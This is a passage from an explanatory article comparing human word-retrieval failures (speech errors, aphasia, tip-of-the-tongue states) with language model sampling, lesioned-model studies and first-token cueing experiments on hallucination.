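where *a* is activation, η is the learning rate, and $d_i$ is 1 for the right word and 0 for every other word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody names a picture of a dog. The feature "mammal" has an activation of 1, "dog" has 0.6, "bat" has 0.3, and the learning rate is 0.5. The connection from "mammal" to "dog" then grows by 0.048, and the connection from "mammal" to "bat" shrinks by about 0.032. When the speaker next needs "bat", it starts from a weaker position, so the same noise is more likely to cause a slip.

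Theorists disagree about where this learning takes place. *Cumulative semantic interference is blind to morphological complexity and originates at the conceptual level* (2022) places it at the conceptual level, before the speaker gets to words. But the paper notes that existing models agree that the difficulty itself arises when the speaker selects a word.

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers questions, so the closest parallel is in training, where Kaplan and colleagues found that new facts interfere with old ones about similar names. In both people and models, learning one thing makes a similar thing harder to produce. The resemblance may go no deeper, but it shows that learning can cause an error about something the speaker once knew.

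### Sampling as noise added to scores

The comparison between slips and sampling has an exact mathematical basis. A program can draw a token from the softmax probabilities, but it can also add random noise to every token's score and pick the highest total. With the right kind of noise, called Gumbel noise, the two procedures give every token the same chance of being picked. The second procedure picks

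$$\arg\max_i\,(u_i + \tau G_i), \qquad G_i = -\ln(-\ln U_i)$$

where $u_i$ is the token's logit, τ is the temperature, and each $U_i$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. To check the result, write $x_i$ for $u_i/\tau$. Token *i* wins if its noisy score lands at some value *z* and every other noisy score lands below *z*. Adding up the chances over all values of *z* gives

$$P(i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{x_i-z}\, e^{-\sum_j e^{x_j-z}}\,dz = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

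which is the softmax formula. Temperature is therefore the size of the noise, and greedy decoding is the case with no noise.

With only two candidates, the model picks the lower-scoring one with probability $1/(1+e^{\Delta/\tau})$, where Δ is the gap between their scores and τ is the temperature. If "cat" scores two units more than "dog", the model picks "dog" 12% of the time at temperature 1 and 2% of the time at temperature 0.5.

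More noise makes slips both more common and more random, but stored structure still affects which slips are more likely. If "fog" scores four units less than "dog", a slip to "dog" is about 55 times as likely as a slip to "fog" at temperature 1 ($e^4$), but only 2.7 times as likely at temperature 4 ($e^1$). "Dog" remains the more likely slip at any temperature.

According to Dell and colleagues' continuity thesis, people with mild aphasia make errors like those of healthy speakers, and people with severe aphasia make errors closer to random output. Ruml and colleagues found that some Italian patients didn't fit this thesis. These patients made many errors that were still far from random, as if only one part of the system had been damaged. A single setting for noise, like a single temperature in a language model, can't reproduce that pattern.

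### Where the noise enters

The mathematics matches, but the noise enters at different points. Dell's network adds noise to every node at every time step, before it selects a word. A language model computes its scores essentially deterministically, and noise enters only when the program draws a token.

A person may know the word "cat" and still fail to retrieve it because noise kept its activation below that of "dog". That error is both a retrieval failure and an effect of noise, so in people the two explanations are compatible. If a language model's weights give "The Stone Roses" a higher score than "Oasis", however, the random draw didn't cause that failure, at least for the first token of the answer, because the same text would produce practically the same scores on every run.

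Noise and weak connections also combine to cause errors. *Lexical retrieval in fluent and nonfluent aphasia* (2025) distinguishes losing a word from losing access to it, and reports that most researchers attribute word-finding failures after a stroke to lost access. The 1997 model represents brain damage as weaker connections or faster decay throughout the network. In a later version by Foygel and Dell, the connections from meanings to words and from words to sounds can weaken separately.

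As a rough illustration, if weaker connections in the two-word example halve the gap between "cat" and "dog" from two units to one, the slip rate rises from 12% to 27% with no change in noise. An observer who saw only that the patient's answers varied might blame noise, although only the strength of the connections had changed. The same caution applies to a language model whose answers vary between runs.

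The contrast between people and language models is less sharp when a model writes a long stretch of "thinking" before it answers. Noise may cause some recall failures in such models, because an unlucky draw in the thinking could lead the model away from a fact it would otherwise have recalled. Gekhman and colleagues found that answers were less accurate when the thinking contained false facts, which fits this possibility, although not every false fact comes from an unlucky draw.

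Dell's model is also closer to a language model than to a person in that it always produces a response. *Maintenance Versus Transmission Deficits*, which applies the model to people with aphasia, notes that it cannot produce "no response". When a patient says nothing, the researchers distribute that response over the model's five types of error, in proportion to the patient's other errors. The learning model of Oppenheim and colleagues can fail to respond, because it can run out of time without choosing a word.

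### Damaged models and people with aphasia

Several groups have recently damaged language models on purpose and compared the results with aphasia. Yang, Guan and colleagues asked LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images, to name the pictures in a standard clinical test. They damaged one of its 40 layers at a time by replacing some of the weights *w* with $w(1+\epsilon)$, where ε is random noise with a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0.

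The noise flips the sign of between 18% and 31% of the affected weights and stays in place for the whole test, so it resembles an injury more than the momentary noise in Dell's model. The damaged model called peas "corn" and a pen "Pencil", and for a tractor it produced "sassd". The researchers tested only the 158 pictures, out of 175, that the undamaged model had named correctly, so the damage caused these errors, and they are weak evidence about why an intact model hallucinates.

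Yang and colleagues tried 4,000 combinations of layer, extent and strength of damage, with 50 random seeds each. For 97.8% of the 278 patients, at least one run matched the patient's results in six or more of seven response categories, to within the amount that a patient's own scores vary between tests. This is less impressive than it sounds, because they had 200,000 runs in which to find a match for each patient.

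A fairer comparison used only five randomly drawn settings for each patient. With these settings, the damaged model matched at least six categories for 34.9% of patients. Artificial profiles, which kept the range of each category but broke the links between categories, did so for 25.8%. When matching five categories was enough, the damaged model had no advantage. The damage seems to produce some realistic combinations of errors, but the advantage over artificial profiles is modest.

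The exception was words that only sound like the target, such as "hat" for "cat". They made up at most about 8% of responses even in the most susceptible layer, while patients who mainly made this kind of error made it on 38% of pictures. One would expect this from a system with no stage for retrieving sounds.

A largely overlapping team then tested whether people and the language model have difficulty with the same pictures. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) liken the competition between tokens in a softmax to the competition between words in Dell's model. They predicted that errors arising from this competition would fall on the same pictures for patients and the language model, and that errors of sound would not. Across 175 pictures and 88 patients, the correlation between the two was 0.50 for rates of correct answers and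 0.32 for rates of semantic errors. The correlations for words that only sounded similar to the target (0.11) and for nonwords unlike the target (0.08) were not distinguishable from zero.

The results fit the prediction, but they don't separate the two groups of errors as cleanly as the paper suggests. The 95% interval for the correlation is 0.17 to 0.46 for semantic errors and −0.04 to 0.26 for similar-sounding words, so the two overlap. Nonwords that resemble the target also showed a correlation (0.35), although theories of speech usually place them in the sound stage. General difficulty could explain part of the agreement, since pictures such as a stethoscope are hard for both the patients and the model. Apart from non-responses, the patients' most frequent error on a picture never matched the model's.

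*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) demonstrates another weakness of searching for damage that imitates a patient. The researchers switched off sets of attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention, until a model's retelling of a story or a recipe resembled a chosen type of aphasia. They succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts across 11 models. But when models damaged to imitate Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia answered other prompts, only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type. The damage still impaired the models' language, but the resemblance to a particular syndrome mostly disappeared outside the text used in the search.

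Claims that damaged models' errors closely resemble aphasia therefore need a comparison that includes the differences. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) reported that targeted damage "reliably mimics clinical aphasia patterns". In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set weights to zero in five small models, then scored the output for the same symptoms as 6,000 human texts, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia. Every symptom appeared in the models, but in very different proportions. Models got stuck in repetition in 43.4% of outputs, against 10.9% of the human texts. Greedy decoding, which encourages loops, may account for some of that.

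The difference in word-finding is harder to attribute to decoding. Roll and colleagues found signs of word-finding difficulty in 22.2% of the human texts and 0.3% of the models' outputs. Another language model scored the texts, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is very large. Damaged models produced loops, irrelevant text and wrong words, but their output almost never showed the halting search of a person who knows a word is missing.

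## What tip-of-the-tongue states show about failed retrieval

That halting search is easiest to observe in a tip-of-the-tongue state. The speaker often recognises the missing word when somebody else says it, so an experimenter can check whether it was in memory, which makes these states a good way to test for recall failures. Alan Brown (1991), in *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience*, concludes that people have about one a week, more often as they get older, and find the missing word during the episode about half the time.

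### What people know about a word they can't say

In *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*, Roger Brown and David McNeill (1966) made the first systematic collection of tip-of-the-tongue states. They read 56 students the definitions of 49 rare words, including "nepotism" and "sampan". Students who felt that a word was about to come back guessed its first letter and number of syllables, and listed any other words that came to mind. The experimenters then read out the word, and the students noted whether it was the one they had been looking for. For "sampan", a kind of boat, students listed "Saipan", "Siam" and "sarong" as similar in sound, and "barge", "houseboat" and "junk" as similar in meaning.

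The students reported 360 tip-of-the-tongue states. In 233 of them, they recognised the word or recalled the one they had been seeking, so Brown and McNeill could score their guesses. The students guessed the first letter correctly 57% of the time, and the number of syllables equally often. The syllable result is weaker than it looks, because always answering "three" would have been right 42% of the time. First letters are much harder to guess. Only 8% of the words that students listed as similar in meaning shared the missing word's first letter, compared with 49% of those listed as similar in sound.

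People can also know the grammar of a word they can't retrieve. Every Italian noun is masculine or feminine, and for objects the choice is arbitrary: "sasso" (masculine) and "pietra" (feminine) both mean "stone". Vigliocco, Antonini and Garrett (1997), in *Grammatical Gender Is on the Tip of Italian Tongues*, gave 60 students the definitions of 54 nouns and asked them to guess the gender of any word they couldn't find. The guesses were right 84% of the time when the defined word turned out to be the one the student was looking for, and 53% of the time, about chance, when it wasn't. Students who reported nothing correct about the sound of the word they were looking for still got its gender right 80% of the time.

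This is good evidence that the speaker has retrieved the lemma but not the sounds, since the meaning alone doesn't reveal the gender. However, the students decided whether the word was theirs after guessing its gender, and a match may have made them readier to accept it. Such a bias would only move correct guesses from one group to the other, so it wouldn't change the combined total. In the published counts, 550 of 879 guesses across both groups were right, or 63%, when guessing alone would give about 50%, so the students did know at least some of the genders.

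### Weak connections or a rival word

Theorists have two main explanations for why the sounds don't come. In 1991, Deborah Burke, Donald MacKay and colleagues proposed that the connections leading to the sounds are too weak to pass on enough activation. *Phonological Priming Effects on Word Retrieval and Tip-of-the-Tongue Experiences* (James and Burke, 2000) explains why sounds are more vulnerable than meanings. Many connections converge within the network of meanings, but sounds generally depend on single connections, so one weak link can hold up the whole word. Connections strengthen with use and weaken with disuse and age, which would explain why people mostly get stuck on rare words and words they haven't used recently.

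The other explanation is that a similar-sounding word comes to mind first and blocks the right one. Such words do come to mind; for example, either Brown or McNeill thought of Congress, Corinth and Concord when he was trying to remember the name of a relative's street, which was Cornish.

If weak connections cause the failure, coming across a word that sounds like the missing one should help, because it strengthens the connections that both words share. If rival words cause the failure, a similar-sounding word should make the missing word harder to retrieve.

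An influential experiment by Gregory Jones (1989) favoured the blocking explanation. Jones gave participants a definition, such as that of "alchemy", together with a second word. Participants reported more tip-of-the-tongue states when the second word sounded like the answer, as "axial" does slightly, than when it didn't. *Age, blocking and the tip of the tongue state* (Maylor, 1990) found the same effect in people aged 52 to 78, although it shrank with age.

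However, Jones had used a different set of definitions for each type of second word. Meyer and Bock (1992), in *The tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon*, showed that the definitions he had paired with similar-sounding words were unusually hard. When students saw the definitions without any second word, they found the answers to these about 40% less often than to the ones he had paired with unrelated words.

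When Meyer and Bock paired every definition with every type of cue, the blocking effect disappeared. Their 411 students gave 1,013 right answers after a similar-sounding cue, 951 after a cue related in meaning and 917 after an unrelated one. In a second experiment, students saw the cue only after failing to find the word. They then found 108 words with similar-sounding cues, 49 with cues related in meaning and 28 with unrelated ones.

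These students could have used the cue to guess, for example by searching for words with the same first letter. James and Burke prevented this by disguising the cues. People who couldn't answer a question read ten words aloud and rated how hard each was to pronounce, supposedly as a separate task. For half the questions, five of the ten words shared some sounds with the answer, as "indigent" and "truncate" do with "abdicate". The question then appeared again. The table gives the percentage of answers that people eventually found.

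| First response | Age group | After some similar-sounding words | After unrelated words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip of the tongue | Young | 69.7% | 47.5% |
| Tip of the tongue | Older | 73.6% | 57.8% |
| Don't know | Young | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Don't know | Older | 7.3% | 8.4% |

Similar-sounding words helped people in a tip-of-the-tongue state find the word, but made no real difference to people who had said they didn't know it. This is what we would expect if weak connections cause tip-of-the-tongue states, since strengthening a connection can't help if the word isn't in memory. The experiment was small, with 33 people in this comparison and only a few tip-of-the-tongue states each. Still, 21 of the 28 people whose results differed between the two conditions did better with the similar-sounding words, and none reported using them as cues.

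Disguising the cue matters because a cue that makes guessing easier can lead people to the right answer even if they didn't already know it. In an earlier experiment, Kozlowski told people that the cue sometimes rhymed with the answer, and rhymes then helped those who didn't know the word as much as those who had it on the tip of their tongue.

Ageing fits both explanations. Connections may weaken with age, or older people may become worse at suppressing rival words. Ouyang, Cai and Zhang (2020), in *Aging Effects on Phonological and Semantic Priming in the Tip-of-the-Tongue*, tried to separate these possibilities by having young and older Mandarin speakers name famous faces. They used two formulas from earlier work by Gollan and Brown. If somebody sees *N* faces, names *G* of them and has *T* tip-of-the-tongue states in which they later confirm the name, then

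$$\text{failure at sounds} = \frac{T}{G+T}, \qquad \text{failure at meaning} = \frac{N-(G+T)}{N}$$

Suppose a person sees 100 faces, names 60 and has 15 confirmed tip-of-the-tongue states. Retrieval of meaning fails for the other 25 faces, or 25% of the 100. Retrieval of sounds fails for 15 of the remaining 75, or 20%. The 20% rate is the human counterpart of the share of stored facts that a language model fails to recall.

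The older speakers failed more often at the sounds but not at the meaning, even after Ouyang and colleagues controlled for each person's ability to suppress irrelevant information, which favours weak connections as the explanation. But older people also tend to know more words, so there are more words they can fail to retrieve. *Impact of knowledge and age on tip-of-the-tongue rates* found no difference between age groups after controlling for how much people knew. Ouyang and colleagues' formula partly accounts for this by leaving out names that a person never reached.

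A wrong word may still prolong a tip-of-the-tongue state that it didn't cause. Burke and colleagues found that people took much longer to find the missing word when a wrong one kept coming to mind. They argue that the wrong word comes to mind because the right one is unavailable, and that its recent activation then makes it easier to retrieve for a while.

Some newer evidence supports blocking more directly. *The Relationship Between the Phonological Processing Network and the Tip-of-the-Tongue Phenomenon* (Gong, He and colleagues, 2025) used brain scans of 576 adults and found that people with better-connected regions for processing speech sounds had more tip-of-the-tongue states when naming famous faces. Gong and colleagues suggest that a richer network of sounds contains more rivals, but they inferred that richness from brain connections. *The Tip-of-the-Tongue Phenomenon* (Xie and Wang,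 2026) reviews other scans that link frequent tip-of-the-tongue states to poorer connections between language areas, which suggests the opposite. The cueing experiments are better evidence about causes because the researchers changed which words people read instead of comparing people who may differ in many other ways.

### How a failure can become a habit

Getting stuck on a word once makes people more likely to get stuck on it again. Oliver and Humphreys (2019), in *Phonological Interlopers Tend to Repeat When Tip-of-the-Tongue States Repeat*, gave 40 students the same test twice, a week apart. The test had 70 definitions of real words and 10 of words that don't exist. Whenever students didn't know a word or had it on the tip of their tongue, they thought aloud for 15 seconds. They then saw the right answer and said whether it was the word they had in mind.

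Although they had seen the answers, the students got stuck again on 84 of 312 words, or 27%. The rate was 41% for words they had failed to find the first time and 15% for words they had found by themselves within the 15 seconds. Of the words they had said they didn't know, 14% were on the tip of their tongue a week later.

Students sometimes also repeated the same information. The main result was that, when they did, the information concerned the word's sound or spelling in 13 of 22 repeated tip-of-the-tongue states (59%) and 7 of 57 repeated "don't know" responses (12%). Among all repeated responses, including those with no repeated information, the shares were 13 of 84 (15%) and 7 of 423 (2%). The difference is still large, but most repeated tip-of-the-tongue states included no repeated sound or spelling.

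Little of the repeated information, which Oliver and Humphreys call "interlopers", consisted of rival words. In ten of the 13 cases, it was one or two letters, usually correct, such as "v" for "vineyard". The only different real word was "speedometer", for "odometer". The results therefore give little support to blocking. They fit better with a search that stops at the same incomplete set of sounds each time, although Oliver and Humphreys acknowledge that the students may have remembered what they had said a week earlier.

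Humphreys and colleagues explain the repetition as error learning. The first failure may occur by chance, when noise combines with a weak connection. While the speaker struggles, the connection between the lemma and the incomplete set of sounds grows stronger, so the same failure becomes more likely next time. This is a form of Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between units that are active together, whether or not the result is correct. In its simplest form, with η for the learning rate and *a* for activation, the change in a connection from unit *j* to unit *i* is

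$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, a_i\, a_j$$

Suppose the lemma has an activation of 1, the right sounds 0.3, the incomplete set 0.6, and the learning rate is 0.5. The connection to the right sounds then grows by 0.15 and the connection to the incomplete set by 0.30, so the error is strengthened more than the right answer. With the same numbers, the learning rule in Oppenheim and colleagues' model, which compares each word's activation with the right answer, would instead strengthen the connection to the right sounds by about 0.07 and weaken the other by about the same amount. Error learning therefore requires the struggle to retrieve the word to leave a trace that seeing the right answer afterwards doesn't fully remove.

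In experiments that Humphreys ran with Warriner in 2008 and D'Angelo in 2015, tip-of-the-tongue states were more likely to recur when people had more time to struggle before seeing the answer. The experimenters set that time, so it didn't depend on how hard the word was. This is the best evidence against another explanation, that the states recur because some words are just hard for some people.

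People were less likely to get stuck again on words they had found by themselves, but this is weaker evidence, because easier words are both more likely to come back within 15 seconds and less likely to cause trouble a week later. The results with cues distinguish the explanations better. When a cue about a word's sound helped people find it, they were less likely to get stuck on it again, while cues about meaning had no such effect. Familiarity with the question doesn't seem to cause recurrence either, since Oliver, Li and colleagues (2019) found in *Neither Cue Familiarity nor Semantic Cues Increase the Likelihood of Repeating* that making the question more familiar didn't increase it.

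A person who fails to retrieve the same word week after week may still know it, and the failure may have started as noise. A language model with fixed weights can't develop a habit of failing this way just by answering questions.

### When the feeling is mistaken

People who feel that a word is on the tip of their tongue often have the wrong word in mind. On Oliver and Humphreys' first test, students said the right answer was not the word they had been thinking of in 292 of 604 reported states, or 48%. The researchers excluded these cases from their analysis. James and Burke's figures imply similar rates in their second experiment, about 47% for young adults and 41% for older ones.

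These reports aren't necessarily illusions, because the person may be searching for a real word that doesn't fit the definition. But people also have the feeling when no answer exists. *Locating tip-of-the-tongue in lexical retrieval* (Ball, 2025) describes experiments by Schwartz that produced tip-of-the-tongue states with unanswerable questions, such as one about the currency of a country that doesn't exist.

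The most serious challenge concerns partial knowledge. Huebert, McNeely-White and Cleary (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Tip-of-the-Tongue States and Partial Recollective Experience*, found that people volunteered more partial information in tip-of-the-tongue states than at other times, but that it was no more accurate. Scientific American's *That Tip-of-the-Tongue Feeling May Be an Illusion* gives averages across several of the experiments, in which students answered general knowledge questions. First-letter guesses were right about 11% of the time in tip-of-the-tongue states and 8% otherwise, but the students thought they were right 58% of the time in these states and 7% otherwise. Ball notes that people in these states tend to guess common first letters, so even the small gain in accuracy may not come from partial knowledge.

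The 11% accuracy is far below the 57% that Brown and McNeill reported, probably partly because they scored only states in which the student had identified the word. This leaves out cases where the student didn't know the word. Meyer and Bock's first experiment counted every reported state, and about 20% of the first letters were right when the cue didn't share the answer's first letter. Brown and McNeill's students also guessed the first letter before deciding whether the word was the one they had been looking for, so a correct guess may have made them more willing to accept it. The counts that ruled out this problem for Italian gender aren't available for first letters. The type of question may matter too, since rare words and trivia answers can be hard for different reasons.

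Familiarity with the question might cause the feeling if partial knowledge doesn't. Ball describes experiments by Metcalfe and colleagues in which people learned pairs of words and later tried to recall the second word from the first. The number of tip-of-the-tongue states depended on how often people had seen the first word, not on how well they had learned the pair. On this account, a familiar question makes people feel that they ought to know the answer, so they search harder and produce more guesses.

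Still, the feeling carries some information. In *Socially Shared Feelings of Imminent Recall*, people who answered on their own picked the right word from four options after 91% of tip-of-the-tongue states and 74% of other failures. Scientific American reports a similar gap from earlier research, 55% versus 42%. A "don't know" response isn't fully reliable either, since Koriat and Lieblich (1974) found that people who gave one still had some correct partial information.

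Schwartz and Metcalfe (2011) combined the two views. They proposed that retrieval may bring back part of the word, and a separate monitoring process judges whether this makes success likely. The feeling results from that judgement, so it can be wrong, though it often reflects actual partial retrieval. *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States* (Cleary and Schwartz, 2025) also defines the state as a feeling about retrieval. A person's confidence that they know a word is therefore evidence that they do, but their knowledge still needs to be tested.

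### Telling lost knowledge from blocked access

Neuropsychologists needed such tests because patients with brain damage may have lost a word's meaning or may only be unable to retrieve it. Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice drew this distinction in a 1979 study of a patient who had trouble reading, and their work led to a set of criteria for telling the two apart. Three of these criteria also apply to healthy people and to language models.

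Three kinds of evidence can help distinguish lost words from stored words that a patient can't reach. If a patient has lost 40 of 100 words, they should miss the same 40 on every test. If access fails at random 40% of the time, they should miss only about 16 words on both of two tests (0.4 × 0.4 × 100). A hint can also help someone reach a stored word but can't restore a lost one. Finally, Warrington and Shallice expected common words to survive damage to storage better than rare ones, but blocked access to affect both about equally.

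Memory researchers add a fourth test, recognition. When a student couldn't recall a word, Brown and McNeill still counted it as known if the student recognised it without further training.

Tip-of-the-tongue states can be used to test these criteria, because they are access failures by most accounts and the person often demonstrably knows the word. Cues pass the test if they don't make guessing easier. Consistency and frequency do much worse. In Oliver and Humphreys' study, students got stuck again on 41% of the words they had failed to find, although tip-of-the-tongue states made up only 13% of valid responses on the second test. The states also mainly involve rare words, a pattern that should indicate lost knowledge under the frequency criterion. Recognition is useful but lenient. With four options, a person who knows nothing will be right a quarter of the time, and someone with a vague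 memory will do better without being able to recall the word.

| Criterion | Suggests lost knowledge | Suggests blocked access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same items fail every time | Different items fail each time | Error learning can make a blocked item fail repeatedly |
| Cues | Hints don't help | A hint brings out the answer | Some hints make guessing easier |
| Frequency | Rare items fail much more often | Rare and common items fail about equally | People get stuck mainly on rare words they know |
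| Recognition | Choices are no better than chance | The person picks the right answer | A vague memory or a lucky guess can be enough |

Brenda Rapp and Alfonso Caramazza made a more basic objection in 1993. They argued that the criteria follow from the distinction between storage and access only if a theory specifies how the mind stores and retrieves words, and no one had supplied such a theory with the criteria. They also pointed out that patients don't divide neatly into two groups, because the same patient may appear to have lost knowledge by one criterion and blocked access by another.

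Suppose, for example, that brain damage weakens a stored word so much that, with ordinary noise, the patient retrieves it half the time. The patient's answers would vary from day to day, and a hint would probably help. Both criteria would indicate blocked access, although the damage is to the stored word itself.

The distinction between storage and access may not hold in some systems. Dell's network stores the word "cat" only as connections to meanings and sounds, so weakening those connections damages both storage and access. A language model likewise uses the same weights to store facts and to retrieve them. Cues can still show that a model has stored more than its first answer suggests, but if a fact needs a strong cue, whether it is weakly stored or hard to retrieve is partly a matter of definition.

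## Whether the right answer is within reach when a model gives a wrong one

People who know a word but can't produce it can often find it once they hear its first sound. Researchers can run a similar test on a language model by writing the first token of its reply and letting it continue. They can also check how probable the right answer was when the model gave a wrong one. Two papers from 2026 used these methods on a large scale. Both suggest that the right answer is often within reach, but they differ on how often a wrong answer starts correctly.

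### Supplying the first token

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Jaewon Sok and colleagues tested 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of English factual questions. Each model answered every question twice with greedy decoding, once unaided and once with the first token of the right answer already in place. With *x* for the prompt, $t_1$ for that token and ⊕ for joining two pieces of text,

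$$\text{cued answer} = t_1 \oplus \text{Greedy}(x \oplus t_1)$$

If the right answer is a single token, the cue reveals the whole answer. The main results therefore cover only answers of two or more tokens, which excludes about a tenth of the English questions.

| Model | Wrong without the cue | Errors the cue corrected | Right answers the cue spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 94% | 21.6% | 37.2% |
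| Gemma 3, 27B | 33% | 44.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 38% | 46.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 25% | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 32% | 44.5% | 4.8% |

Across the 16 models, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, and at least 40% in all but the three weakest. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected about the same share of them.

Lenient grading doesn't explain the result. Another language model graded the answers, and one of the researchers checked 200 of its grades. The researcher agreed with 93% of them, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements the grader had marked a correct answer wrong.

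The token also has to be the right one. A random first token lowered accuracy by 22.7 points on average, while a neutral opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", changed it by less than a point. In two Llama models, using the most probable wrong token lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points. That drop is unsurprising, since the wrong token also replaced the start of answers that would have been right.

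Longer cues corrected fewer additional errors. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer cues combined. In the largest model of each family, 15% to 19% of errors remained even when the cue was the whole answer. One reason is that a model may keep writing after the cue, as when Llama turned "Colorado" into "Colorado River".

### Guessing from the cue

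One objection is that the cue gives away part of the answer. If a model is asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympics and is given the first letter, "P", it can guess "Paris" without knowing the fact. The same problem affected experiments on people in which rhymes helped participants who didn't know the word.

The first token often reveals more than the first letter. In the English tests, it averaged between three and four characters, though for 20% to 31% of questions it had only one. The largest Qwen model gained about 8 points from one-character cues and 17 points from cues of four or more characters. In Russian, where the first token is often a single letter, the gains were among the smallest of the seven languages tested. The information in the cue clearly matters, but it may not account for the whole effect.

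Sok and colleagues began by listing the most probable first tokens of the answer for the two larger Llama models, taking just enough to cover 95% of the probability. In about two fifths of the errors, the right first token was on the list but the model produced a different one. The cue corrected about half of these errors, where its role was mostly to select among tokens already on the list.

Guessing is a bigger concern for the other three fifths of the errors, where the right start wasn't on the model's list. The cue corrected 40% of these errors in the smaller model and 45% in the larger. Trying every start on the list would have corrected only about a quarter, even if someone then picked out the right answer.

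Cues had an advantage over the model's own candidates of about 8 points when the first token belonged to only one answer in the dataset, and 10 to 16 points when 2 to 20 answers shared it. If the models were only guessing from the letters, the advantage should have been largest for cues that fit a single answer. A token that fits 20 answers doesn't identify the right one, so the model must also have used the question.

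In another check, the researchers gave each Llama model no cue and had it write out its reasoning and answer each question 16 times. They counted a question as solvable if at least one answer was right. Of the questions the smaller model had first got wrong, it could solve 77% of those that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% overall. For the larger model, the figures were 62% and 47%.

Sok and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had stored those facts, and they attribute the criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But Calderon's storage test was stricter. It required most of a model's answers to be right, whereas a model can easily get one right answer in 16 by luck.

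The cue also corrected 27% to 34% of the errors that reasoning never solved. In James and Burke's experiment, similar-sounding words made no real difference to people who had said they didn't know the answer. The models had probably stored some of these facts but failed to retrieve them in 16 attempts, and probably used the cue to guess others.

### The crossed-cue control

To separate recognition from guessing, Sok and colleagues compared the right start with a wrong one that should be just as easy to guess from. They used four models and only questions whose right start wasn't among the model's own candidates. The procedure had four steps:

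1. Pair two questions whose answers are of the same type, such as two places or two people, and whose right starts are about equally probable.
2. Give each question its own right start and let the model finish the answer.
3. Give each question its partner's start, which can't begin a right answer to it, and let the model finish again.
4. Compare how confident the model is while it finishes each answer.

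They measured confidence by the average entropy of the tokens that follow the cue, with a minus sign so that a higher number means more confidence:

$$\text{confidence} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens and $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities at token *t*.

Suppose the answers to two paired questions are "Paris" and "London". If the model hasn't learned which city hosted the 1900 Olympics, "P" and "L" should be about equally useful for guessing a city. If it has, it should complete "P" more confidently. Some tokens make any model confident, as "Leon" does because "ardo" usually follows it. These effects cancel out because each token is the right start for one question and the wrong start for the other.

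The models followed both right and wrong starts. The smaller Llama changed its original answer on 74% of questions after a right start and on 78% after a wrong one, so a changed answer is weak evidence of what a model knows. The model's confidence in its answer is better evidence. Among pairs with well-matched probabilities, the right start led to the more confident answer in 60% of cases for Gemma, 64% for Qwen, and 65% and 67% for the two Llama models. Chance would give 50%, and with at least 1,485 questions per model, the difference is too large to be luck.

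The effect is modest, however. Suppose that a model recognises the right start in a share *s* of cases and is otherwise equally likely to be more confident about either one. It then prefers the right start in $s + (1-s)/2$ of cases. On this simple reading, results of 60% to 67% mean that the models recognised the right start in about 20% to 33% of cases.

The control also leaves partial knowledge as a possible explanation. A model may have learned that Paris has hosted the Olympics but not when, and it would still finish "P" more confidently than the start of a city that never hosted them. Pairing answers by narrower types, such as cities with cities, lowered the smaller Llama's preference only slightly, from 72% to 69% on a measure that scores each pair as a whole. But "city" is still a much broader type than "Olympic host". The result rules out guessing based only on the type of answer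 or the popularity of a start, but it doesn't show that the model had learned the exact fact.

### Recognising a start without finding it

If models can recognise a correct start to an answer, they might be able to find one by trying every possibility. Sok and colleagues tested this with the smaller Llama. For each question, the program took the most probable first token beginning with each letter from A to Z and each digit from 0 to 9, and the model completed all 36 answers. The program then picked one answer using only the model's probabilities.

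| Method | Exact matches with an accepted answer |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% |
| Most common of 16 sampled answers | 51.6% |
| Best of the 36 answers by total probability | 52.2% |
| Right first token supplied | 64.9% |
| Any of the 36 answers right | 64.2% |

The search produced a right answer for 64.2% of questions but selected one for only 52.2%. When the model's own first character was wrong, it finished the right character more confidently than the typical alternative in 83% of cases, but it was more confident about the right character than about its own choice in only 40%.

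The model's "recognition" is more limited than that of a person in a tip-of-the-tongue state, who usually accepts the missing word at once when somebody says it. The model could distinguish a right start from an arbitrary one, but usually not from the wrong start it already preferred. Sok and colleagues conclude that choosing between starts will need evidence from outside the model, such as a retrieved document.

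### Probability on the right answer

The other way to ask whether an answer is within reach is to measure its probability just before the model gets it wrong. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, did this for 18 Llama and Qwen models, with some of the same researchers as the cueing study. One answer can have several accepted names, so they added up the probabilities of every token that could begin one of them. For a concept *c*, question *Q* and step *t*,

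$$P_{\text{mass}}(t;c) = \sum_{v \in S_c} P(v \mid Q, y_{<t})$$

where $S_c$ is the set of possible first tokens for that concept and $y_{<t}$ is the text the model has written so far. In short answers from models trained to follow instructions, the step that matters is usually the first.

In their main example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave the different spellings of this answer a total probability of 0.501, including 0.244 for "Saint", 0.131 for "C" and 0.115 for "St". It gave 0.312 to "Mos", the first token of the wrong answer "Moscow". Greedy decoding picks the most probable single token, so it picked "Mos" even though the right answer had a higher total probability.

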